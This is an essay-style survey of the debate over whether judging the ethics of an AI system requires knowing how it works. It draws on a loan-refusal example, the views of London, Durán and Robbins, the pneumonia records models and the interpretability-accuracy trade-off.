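# Whether judging the ethics of using an AI system requires knowing how it works

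## What is being asked and the terms it uses

Many guidelines on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), and some laws, require that people be able to see how an AI system works or get an explanation of its outputs. This requirement is usually called transparency, explainability or explicability. It became prominent in the late 2010s, as banks, hospitals, courts and police forces came to rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. Those rules are often too complicated for anyone to follow. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the requirement is sound, partly because they mean different things by it.

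Most of this discussion uses an invented case. A woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a model, bought from a software company, that estimates how likely she is to default (stop repaying). The estimate is 30 percent. The bank doesn't lend to anyone above 20 percent, so a loan officer sends her a refusal. The model consists of millions of interdependent numbers, and even the engineers who built it cannot say what in her application produced the estimate. In trials on past loans, it distinguished borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid more reliably than the bank's staff did. What must someone know to judge whether the bank acts ethically in refusing her?

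### Two claims about necessity

One common answer is that the person must know the model's workings, the internal process that turns an application into an estimate. That can mean either of two claims. The *evidential claim* is that nobody can find out whether a use of AI is wrong without knowing the model's workings. The *moral claim* is that a use of AI is wrong unless someone can explain the model's workings.

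The evidential claim and the moral claim could each be true without the other, though people often confuse them. If only the evidential claim is true, the bank may be treating the applicant well, but nobody will ever be able to tell. If only the moral claim is true, knowing that nobody can explain how the system works is enough to conclude that the bank is doing wrong.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, sets out an argument that combines the two. According to this argument, decisions this important must not rest on considerations such as skin colour, and people cannot make sure of that with an opaque model, so using one is wrong. The argument depends on the evidential claim that only seeing how the model works could give this assurance, and on the moral premise that acting without the assurance is itself wrong. Someone could reject either without rejecting the other.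 For example, showing that tests from outside would catch the bias would refute the evidential claim but not the moral premise.

Knowledge of how an AI system works is *necessary* for judging a use of it if every well-founded judgment depends on that knowledge. A single sound judgment made without it would refute this general claim. The knowledge is *sufficient* if someone who had it would need to know nothing else to judge the use. That is much harder to believe, because two banks could use the same model for different purposes, one to avoid loans that borrowers cannot repay and the other to find people desperate enough to accept ruinous terms.

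In the moral claim, calling explainability necessary means that using an AI system is impermissible if its workings can't be explained, whatever good it does. If explainability were also sufficient, any use that could be explained would be permissible. Hardly anyone thinks so, since a bank could clearly explain that it refuses people because of their race. Many who make the moral claim apply it only to decisions that significantly affect someone, such as loans, diagnoses and prison sentences, so an opaque chess program is not a counterexample.

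### What there is to know, and who might know it

The workings are only one of the things that a person might want to know about the bank's model.

| What one might know | In the loan case | Who could most easily learn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The workings | How the figures in this application combine into 30 percent | Nobody in full; the developer can inspect every number without being able to follow the whole |
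| How the developer made the system | Which past loans supplied the data, who labelled the records and on what terms, whether the training target was missed payments or lost profit | The developer; the bank, if its contract allows |
| How the system performs | How often the estimates prove right, and for which groups of applicants | The bank; a regulator with access to its records |
| The rules and purposes of its use | What the estimate is for, why the cut-off is 20 percent, who may overrule it | The bank; anyone, if the bank publishes them |

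The suspected problem determines which of these is relevant. Amazon's experimental program for scoring job applications favoured men. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, attribute this to the training data, past applications that had come mostly from men, which is a fact about how Amazon made the program. They also describe how an algorithm at the retailer Target correctly inferred from a teenage girl's purchases that she was pregnant. Baby coupons that arrived at her home then revealed the pregnancy to her father. The complaint against Target concerns what the company did with a correct answer, so better knowledge of the algorithm's arithmetic would add little to it.

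Hayes and colleagues conclude that transparency is always of something, for some audience and for some purpose. It exists when relevant and understandable information is available and accessible to that audience and sufficient for the purpose. Information can exist but be inaccessible, as when a model's owner declines to release it, or it can be accessible but useless. They add that complete transparency of the algorithm itself is "not always necessary or sufficient".

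In the loan case, the audience for an explanation could be the developer, the user (here the bank and its loan officer), the affected person, a regulator or the public, and an explanation that helps one of them may not help another. Robbins gives the example of a program that diagnoses a brain tumour and marks the regions of the scan that counted most. A physician can use those marks, but most patients cannot. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that her debts were too high relative to her income cannot tell whether the ratio was bad enough to warrant a refusal. Robbins thinks the purpose of an explanation is human control, the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision, so he thinks it should go to the person who uses the system. He grants that other purposes, such as letting the applicant contest an error or find out what to change before she applies again, require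 giving her an explanation.

Opacity varies with the audience too. Hayes and colleagues trace it to three sources: the owner keeps the system secret, the person examining it lacks the technical skill, or the system is too complex even for experts. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a competent interpreter can often make up for a lack of skill. Neither helps much with complexity, the source of the loan model's opacity. The philosophical dispute is mostly about complexity, because a bank that hides a simple formula could explain its decisions if it chose to.

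### The terms, applied to the loan

*Transparency* means openness to inspection, so any claim of transparency needs to specify what is open. The bank is transparent about its rules if it publishes the 20 percent cut-off, and about performance if it publishes the model's error rates. It is transparent about how the model works only if someone can follow the calculation. Robbins points out that a company may disclose its training data and still have no explanation for any particular decision. The term is still used loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three things called transparency, each governed differently.

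*Explainability* is narrower. It means being able to tell a person why a system gave a particular output, which Robbins distinguishes from how the system produced it. He quotes a technical description of how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks its moves: it simulates many continuations and plays the move that the simulations visited most. That description fits every move selected this way, so a puzzled opponent can't learn from it why AlphaGo chose a particular one. Similarly, a bank could send the sentence "Your application resembled those of people who defaulted" to everyone it refuses, so it doesn't explain why one applicant was refused. Robbins wants an explanation to give the considerations that counted in her case, such as her debt-to-income ratio.

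The bank could get such an explanation in two ways. It could replace the model with an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree that refuses the loan if debt payments exceed 40 percent of income or if the applicant missed two payments last year, and otherwise lends. A loan officer can apply these rules by hand, and the rules themselves are the explanation. Or the bank could keep the opaque model and add a *post hoc explanation*, which a second method produces afterwards by approximating the model, for example by changing figures in the application and recording how the estimate changes. The result might be that the applicant's debts mattered most, but this is an inference about the model and can be wrong. Robbins (2019) called the best such explanations "educated guesses".

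Even a correct explanation may fail to justify the refusal. Philosophers distinguish a *motivating reason*, the consideration that produced a decision, from a *normative reason*, a consideration that makes the decision right whether or not it produced it. (A model has no motives in the ordinary sense, so "motivating reason" here means whatever in the input drove the output.) Suppose that the 30 percent came mainly from the applicant's postcode, which in her city is a fair guide to race, while her debts alone would have led any careful lender to refuse. The postcode is then the motivating reason and the debts are a normative one, so the bank could defend the refusal but not how it was reached. Robbins gives a milder example of a chess player who moves a piece to make the board look more balanced and happens to make the best move. Choosing moves that way makes the player a poor source of advice,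 even though this move was excellent.

*Justification* means showing that good normative reasons support a decision or a use. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London 2019) quotes Swartout's definition for computer systems that give expert advice, in which a justification is an account of why the system's actions are "reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". In lending, one such principle might be that a bank should not make loans that borrowers will probably be unable to repay. People disagree about whether a bank can justify refusing a loan by citing the applicant's debts, or must also show that her debts, and not her postcode, produced the estimate of whether she could repay.

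### Where the demand came from

The demand for explicable AI is older than the term "explicability". In a 2016 article that Robbins quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "not just intelligent machines but intelligible machines". In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published AI principles stating that if a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why.

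*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), the report of a European expert committee, turned the demand into a general principle. The committee compared six sets of AI principles, 47 in all, with the four commonly used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The four carried over well to AI, but all six documents also referred to a need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, which the committee thought needed a principle of its own. It called this principle explicability and defined it as an answer to both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?". *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) specified that the first answer has to be intelligible to non-experts, such as patients and customers, as well as to engineers.

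They justify the addition by arguing that the other four principles depend on it, but much of the knowledge they ask for is not knowledge of how the system works. For AI to do good and avoid harm, they write, people must understand the good or harm it is actually doing. A bank could learn a great deal about that from its records. For AI to respect autonomy, people must know how it would act in their place before they hand a decision over, and trials could supply much of this knowledge too. Knowledge of the workings is most plainly relevant to justice, because people need some understanding of why a bad outcome arose to hold someone accountable for it. Even then, the cause may lie in the data or in the bank's own rules. The committee's practical recommendation goes further than these arguments. It says that when an AI system makes a socially significant decision, anyone the decision concerns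 should be able to get a plain, factual account of how the system reached it. That comes close to the moral claim in its restricted form.

Official bodies took up the idea quickly. The European Union's guidelines of April 2019 made explicability one of four ethical principles (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The Union's data protection law already contained what many read as a right to explanation. UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021, which 193 states adopted, includes "transparency and explainability" among its ten principles (survey, *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, 2025).

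Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made the most thorough early count of the principles in AI ethics guidelines. They collected 84 guidelines, 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies, and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. They counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure all as transparency, so the 73 guidelines did not necessarily all call for explainability. The guidelines also differed widely on what should be disclosed, from source code to investments in AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a smaller comparison by Thilo Hagendorff, counted transparency or openness separately from explainability or interpretability, and found the first pair in 15 guidelines and the second in 10.

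Some official texts are also more cautious than the slogan. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks in its AI Principles (2024) for information on the factors and logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) accepts that unexplained results may be acceptable in some uses but finds them deeply problematic where the data could carry traces of discrimination. Records of past lending could well carry such traces.

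There are three main competing views on cases like the bank's. London, writing about medicine, makes an outcome-based argument, which judges a way of deciding by its results. London argues that tested reliability, meaning how often a system proves right in trials on cases like those it will meet, can justify using a system even if nobody understands how it works. Robbins holds that a decision that can harm someone needs good reasons that people can check, and that this requirement applies to the decision itself, whoever or whatever makes it. The political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a procedural argument, which judges a way of deciding by how it treats people, apart from its results. In Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), an interview that opens with banks that use AI to deny people credit, she argues that applicants have a right to an explanation because they cannot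 speak up for their own interests without one.

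## The view that tested results are enough

London's defence of tested reliability starts from what physicians owe their patients. The argument has three steps:

1. Physicians owe patients the best outcome they can get for them.
2. Trials can measure outcomes without anyone looking inside the system.
3. So a physician who turns down the more accurate of two systems because the other is easier to explain leaves some patients worse off, and needs to show what they gain in return.

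Step 2 contradicts the evidential claim that nobody can judge a use of AI without knowing how the system works. The conclusion counts against the moral claim that it is wrong to use unexplainable systems, whatever good they do.

In an invented example, a hospital screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. An opaque system finds 95 of them and an interpretable one finds 88, with equally many false alarms. If the hospital picks the interpretable system, seven more people go home undiagnosed. London objects to such losses, writing that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". The preference is lethal because missed diagnoses can kill, and it is a prejudice because those who hold it haven't checked whether simplicity benefits patients enough to make up for the missed diagnoses. The charge would not apply to anyone who could show that explanations help patients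 more in some other way. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that they often do, because people misuse accurate advice from opaque systems.

Buijsman also connects the argument to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a verdict is still justified if it came from a consistently applied procedure that mostly convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. On this view, if a well-tested system misdiagnoses a patient, she is unlucky but has not been treated unjustly.

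The law might one day penalise the preference that London criticises. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a physician could in principle be liable for not using a high-performing AI device that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. The article also describes limits to any such duty. Adopting a system is laborious (Britain's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps, 20 of them legally necessary), and the systems are opaque and can be unreliable in real hospitals.

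### London's rule

London proposes that regulators limit each system to the specific tasks for which trials have shown it to be accurate and reliable, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the system on several data sets from different real settings and look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. Before clinicians used it, a prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of reusing old records, would compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Where people already do the same task, researchers would measure their accuracy too. Audits would continue once the system was in use, because clinical conditions change.

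London confines the argument to fields such as medicine, where practitioners often learn that something works before they learn why, unlike in structural engineering. The argument is harder to apply to lending, partly because a patient and her physician both want the right diagnosis, while a more accurate default estimate benefits the bank first and benefits the applicant only if it keeps her out of a loan she couldn't have repaid. Anyone who applies London's argument to the bank must first say whose outcomes count.

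Other defenders of opaque systems ask for more than accuracy. In *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, Prince and Savulescu (2026) hold that using such a system is permissible if it is highly accurate and reliable and other conditions are met, such as patient consent and regulatory oversight. They think the case for using it is strongest when the illness is serious and time is short.

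### What makes a system reliable

London relies mainly on trials. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a broader account of reliability, which they call *computational reliabilism*. It adapts reliabilism, the theory in the philosophy of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. On this account, medical staff may trust a dose it recommends, even if nobody follows the calculation, because the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

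Four indicators give people reason to think a system is reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which shows whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows which methods have worked before. The fourth is expert knowledge, meaning the judgments of the people who build, supervise and use the system. Durán and Jongsma give expert knowledge the most weight in medicine, partly because reliability varies from place to place. They cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and was less reliable at a Copenhagen hospital than at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

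They also argue that post hoc explanations can't replace reliability, because the second program that produces them may be opaque too, and then the same doubt applies to that program. This is a good argument against relying on these explanations alone, but it has much less force against an interpretable model, which needs no second program. They waver on whether a system's workings must be transparent. They say at the outset that computational reliabilism doesn't require this transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque system is reliable.

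Reliability in this sense requires more than a high test score, as a notorious system for classifying faces shows. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorising photographs.

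Durán accepts that the network sorted these photographs well but denies that anyone should believe its verdicts. What counts as a crime depends on the law, and explanations of who commits crimes draw on psychology and on social and economic conditions. The network uses none of this information. In Durán's newer version of the theory, the indicators fall into three types: technical performance, the use of sound scientific knowledge, and whether scientists and the public accept or reject a system after debate and replication. The face network does well only on the first, and Durán is wary even of that, because researchers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

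Durán reached this verdict from what is known about crime and the fact that the network takes in a face and puts out a label. This did not require knowing how the network works, so the example counts against the evidential claim. But it is an easy case, because a face is the network's only input. A loan application may contain hundreds of items, only some of which are sensible grounds for refusal. To judge whether the bank's model relies on those, an expert has to find out which items it uses. Durán concedes something similar in a note, which says that a supporter of post hoc explanation could argue that an explanation would have shown that the network used nothing scientifically relevant. The expert-knowledge indicator may therefore bring back part of the demand for explanations.

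Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability settles what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can say they are putting safety first. A system that ranks treatments by how long they extend life may also serve a patient badly if she mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma think physicians have to discuss what the options would mean for the patient, and can do that without explaining the algorithm.

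### Problems that explanations were meant to solve

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else. If they treat it as the goal, they overlook other ways of getting what they wanted.

One reason for wanting to know how a model works is *justification*. A loan officer might think she has no right to believe the 30 percent estimate unless she knows how the model reached it. Buijsman reports that Krishnan gives a reliabilist answer, on which the officer may believe the estimate if the model is reliable enough. Krishnan also doubts that an account of the workings would help. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper in *Against Interpretability*, gives her comparison with a person who,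 when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description may be true, but it gives no reason to accept the answer.

Another is *non-discrimination*, since explanations might reveal that a model treats a group unfairly. Krishnan replies that the distribution of outcomes can reveal this too. The bank could compare how often it refuses creditworthy applicants of different races. If it refuses them twice as often in one group, it has found a problem, and computer scientists have methods for correcting such biases that don't require an explainable model. But the comparison depends on good records. If the bank misjudged creditworthiness more in one group than in another, its figures could look fair even though its lending was unfair.

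Proponents can try the same strategy on a third problem, *conflicting advice*. A radiologist sees nothing on a scan, but the system reports a tumour. She wants an explanation so that she can decide which of them to believe, and past cases can help her decide that too. The relevant figure is how often the system was right when the two disagreed, rather than its overall accuracy. If biopsies supported the system's reading in 80 of 100 earlier disagreements, she has good reason to order a biopsy now, even though she can't see what the system has detected.

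This works less well when she has information the system lacks. The patient may have had surgery last month, for example, leaving a scar that could pass for a tumour. Few of the earlier disagreements will have been like that, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about this one. If the system marked the region it reacted to, she could see in seconds whether it was the scar. Of the three problems, conflicting advice seems to be where a lack of explanations does the most harm.

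### The pneumonia records

The best-known case against relying on test results concerns a model for pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each factor a weight.

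Another model in the project learned explicit rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model using this rule might recommend sending home some of the people who most needed a hospital.

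The team inferred that the neural network must have learned this pattern too, since it was trained on the same records, but they never saw the pattern inside it. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They still decided against using it because it might have learned similar patterns, for instance that pregnancy lowers risk, which nobody would notice until a patient was harmed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

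Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets with a new type of interpretable model. It adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a curve or small chart of one or two factors that a doctor can read. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the total into a probability. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death, close to the average in these records, and one more point raises the risk to about 23 percent. A doctor can flatten or redraw a curve that looks dangerous. The team trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed. These lower risks probably also reflect earlier or more intensive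 care.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) takes this as proof that high accuracy on test data is not enough. The network had passed its test, and the danger was discovered only because a less accurate model happened to be readable. A better model, also readable, then revealed more of it.

London replies that if the aim is to predict who will die under standard care, the model is right about asthmatics and could help find patients who need more than standard care. If the aim is to predict who would die without treatment, he argues, no model, readable or not, can do so well from these records, because treatment affected every patient's outcome and the records don't describe it in enough detail. With fuller information about treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous outside intensive care. His remedy is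 to ask what the data can show, validate the system on real cases for a particular decision, and use it only for that decision. He also warns that people may mistake a readable model's associations for causes.

Caruana agrees that the pattern is neither right nor wrong in itself. An insurer setting aside money for future care would want it in the model, but a hospital deciding whom to admit would not. He draws the opposite lesson, that people must see what a model has learned to judge whether it suits the purpose.

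Testing on the same records would not have exposed the error. The team held back some patients for testing, but hospitals had treated those patients in the same way, so the asthmatics among them also did well and the model's low estimates looked correct. Checking the asthmatics separately would have given the same result, and correcting the asthma weight would probably have made the model look slightly worse. In a prospective trial where hospitals admitted patients on the model's advice, asthmatics sent home would have begun to die, which would have revealed the error.

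London's rule requires such a trial, so the case refutes only a weaker rule that stops at accuracy on old records. But the 1990s team were deciding whether to begin a clinical trial, and learning from it would have put patients at risk, whereas reading a rule and asking a doctor about it did not. London's reply does not address this advantage of interpretable models. A safer trial could record the model's advice without acting on it. If someone reviewed the disagreements, doctors would then notice that the model recommended sending home patients they were putting in intensive care.

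The case gives little support to the evidential claim in its general form, because the team had good grounds for thinking the neural network unsafe without knowing how it worked. Those grounds came from a different model and from doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma.

The evidence for the loan model has a similar gap. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her. Trials on past loans therefore show how well the model ranks people the bank accepted, but provide much less evidence about those it refused. If loan officers used to accept applicants with poor credit histories only when they had other strong qualifications, the records will make a poor credit history look safer than it is. People can suspect this problem without knowing how the model works, but an overall accuracy figure won't reveal it.

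### Being right by luck

A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be right without knowing that she is. Philosophers generally hold that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. A common explanation is the *safety condition*: a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) apply a version of this condition to medical AI in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They argue that a doctor's belief based on an opaque system's output could easily be false, even if she has evidence that the system functions reliably. If safety is necessary for knowledge, she doesn't know that the output is correct, even when it is.

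A reliabilist can answer that a well-tested system is not like a stopped clock. Durán requires that the system tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good track record alone isn't enough. It is also unclear how much the lack of knowledge matters morally, since physicians often act on probabilities. If a test is right 95 times in 100 and nothing better exists, acting on it can be right, whether or not the physician counts as knowing that the result is correct.

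The objection is stronger when errors are concentrated in one group of patients. A system that is right for 99 percent of nine-tenths of its patients, and for 59 percent of the remaining tenth, is right 95 percent of the time overall. For a patient in that tenth, the system is little better than a coin toss, and her doctor can't tell this from the output. Testing the system separately on different kinds of patient would help if someone had thought to define that group. An explanation might also help by showing the doctor that the system had relied on something irrelevant to this patient.

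### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

London's third step matters in practice only if the more accurate system is also harder to explain. Many people in machine learning assume that it usually is. Grote and Buchholz describe this supposed trade-off as a need to balance accurate predictions against interpretability. If a task involves no such trade-off, a hospital can use the interpretable model without harming patients through less accurate predictions.

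In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a "myth" that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The results of Caruana and colleagues support her. They compared the AUCs of five methods on the pneumonia records and on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

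| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single factors | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs of factors | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many small decision trees into a model nobody can follow, did not do noticeably better than the best additive model. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the networks tested on these pneumonia records in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which puts them roughly level with the additive model.

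The readmission model is readable only in a limited sense, because it has more than 4,000 terms and no doctor will study them all. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they matter for a given patient, which in practice often leaves fewer than 100 to study. Some changes made for human readers did reduce accuracy. When the team replaced exact measurements with ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, the pneumonia model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

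Buijsman cites four studies, published between 2020 and 2022, that did not find a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote finds that designing interpretable models is a more promising way to deal with opacity in medicine than explaining opaque models or trusting them because they are reliable.

The trade-off may still occur in other tasks. Both of Caruana's tasks used tables of named facts, such as age and blood pressure, that each mean something to a doctor. A single pixel in a photograph of a retina has no such meaning, so an additive model of pixels would be neither readable nor much use. London's argument is stronger for images like these, which are among his main examples of what neural networks do well. For records like the hospital's or the bank's, the size of the gap has to be measured, and anyone who argues that using an interpretable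 model would lead to deaths should first build a good one to compare. On readmission, the gap between LogitBoost and the best readable model was 0.0002, which is too small to justify the word "lethal".

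## The view that a decision needs good reasons, not visible workings

Even a very low error rate doesn't show whether a bank had good grounds for refusing a particular loan applicant. Robbins thinks the bank owes her those grounds, but he also thinks most guidelines are wrong to require that the AI be explicable rather than that the decision be explained.

Robbins illustrates this with his daughter. He expects her to explain herself when she hits her brother, because she has hurt someone, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. The first case doesn't show that children must be able to explain everything they do. Similarly, a bank should be able to explain a refusal whether it came from a clerk, a formula or a neural network, but nobody needs to explain a move in a game of Go. The difference is the risk of harm, which for Robbins includes violations of rights.

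Robbins argues that many uses of machine learning carry little such risk, and that a rule requiring all AI to be explicable would ban them needlessly. Banks use opaque models to flag suspicious card payments. A false alarm locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. This is annoying, but she makes the final decision and doesn't need to know what triggered the alarm. Another program analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins would judge it on its accuracy alone.

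The cardiac-arrest program also shows how hard it is to tell which uses are harmless. Robbins says it can't cause harm, because the worst it can do is miss a case the operator would have missed anyway. In a note, he mentions a colleague's worry that operators may come to rely on the program and overlook cases they would once have caught. If that happens, its misses do cause harm. Robbins accepts that proving a use harmless would be very difficult, and that someone would have to set a standard for tolerable risk. *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a commentary on his article from the Norwegian university OsloMet, adds that people will sometimes disagree about whether a decision needs an explanation at all.

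### A dilemma for explainable AI

Robbins also doubts that explicable systems would help with the decisions that do need explaining. He imagines that researchers spend millions on a lending model that explains its decisions and loses no accuracy. The model rejects one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and a loan officer overturns the rejection. It accepts another because her debts are low compared with her savings and her income is high compared with her rent, and the officer agrees. The officer could judge both explanations only because she already knew which considerations were acceptable. The bank could therefore have written a program that uses debts, savings, income and rent and ignores height and neighbourhood, without any machine learning.

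If people don't know which considerations are acceptable, an explanation doesn't help them judge the decision. Suppose a diagnostic system cites the exact shade of a patient's eyes as the reason for its diagnosis. Her physician can't tell whether eye colour is related to the disease. Researchers could test the link, and if it held up, physicians could use eye colour as a sign of the disease without the system. The explanation would have been useful for science, but it could not have justified the diagnosis when the physician first read it.

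The argument has four steps:

1. A decision that can harm someone needs an explanation that a person can check.
2. A person can check it only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can program them directly.
4. So for these decisions, machine learning is either unacceptable or unnecessary.

Robbins concludes that people should leave such decisions to humans or to programs with hand-written rules, and use machine learning for everything else. He accepts a restricted form of the moral claim, since he thinks it is wrong for a bank to let an opaque model refuse loans. But he rejects the usual remedy of making the model explainable.

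Step 3 is doubtful. OsloMet's commentary gives an example of a rule that a bank could program directly: refuse the loan if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2, and otherwise accept. Knowing that debt and income are acceptable considerations doesn't tell the bank where to put the limit. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same point about law schools. A school might agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and still not know how to combine them to decide whether a candidate with better grades is more promising than one with a better test score. Records of how earlier students did could help, and machine learning is a way to extract the answer from them.

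Some considerations are also easy to recognise but almost impossible to program. People can easily recognise a handwritten 7, but they can't write down rules that cover all the ways of writing one. Robbins himself uses this example in later work to explain why machine learning was worth inventing.

Step 2 is also too strong. To reject a bad explanation, the loan officer only needs to recognise an unacceptable consideration when she sees it, as she did with the applicant's height, and she can do that without a complete list of acceptable ones. People can often recognise unacceptable considerations in cases they would never have thought of in advance.

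These objections support using machine learning, but they give less support to opaque models. The bank could choose the acceptable inputs and let a program learn the weights for a readable model, like the additive ones that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. It would then benefit from past data and still be able to explain every refusal. The case for an opaque model, like London's argument, is stronger when the inputs are images.

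### Outputs that people can check

Robbins sees the least need for explanations when AI classifies images. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor does a biopsy, which shows whether the program was right. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) develops this into a distinction between outputs that people can verify and outputs that they can't.

People can check some outputs independently, for example by doing a biopsy or looking at the photograph that supposedly shows a cat. They can judge others, such as moves in a game, by their results. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a human player had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. The move looked strange or even bad at the time but turned out to be brilliant.

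When a hiring program labels someone a "good candidate", no one can verify the label. Hiring committee members can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, and later success doesn't prove that the program was right. The person hired might have been a poor choice who happened to do well, or the program might have passed over someone better. Robbins also counts generated text as unverifiable, since people can check its statements but there is no correct text to compare it with.

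He then asks what a post hoc explanation could add ethically in each class. Where people can verify the output, he thinks it adds nothing, because the biopsy already gives the physician all the control she needs. Where they can't, they have to evaluate the considerations behind the output, so they need an accurate account of those considerations. But nobody can tell whether a post hoc explanation is accurate. Robbins compares it to a translation from a language the reader doesn't know. It is also like asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two committees talk. Such an explanation might fail to show a bank that its model uses race, because the model could be using a combination of facts that stands in for race and that no human would recognise.

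Robbins concludes that people should avoid opaque models wherever they need to understand the reasons. Herzog (2022) takes the opposite view in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, arguing that explicable algorithms strengthen patients' autonomy and welfare, as well as fairness, for example through direct contact between patient and physician.

The argument about verifiable outputs has a gap, because an output can be verifiable without anyone verifying it. If a program calls a mole cancerous, a biopsy follows, but if it calls the mole harmless, there may be no biopsy, and the patient may learn of the mistake only when the cancer has spread. The errors that escape are therefore the most dangerous ones. Robbins notes in the 2019 article that a program for classifying moles did badly on dark skin. He treats this as a problem of performance, which explanations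 would not remedy. That seems right about finding the problem, since tests on different skin colours would reveal it, but explanations may help to fix it. Buijsman points out that, outside AI, people typically use explanations to make sure they change a decision process in the right way.

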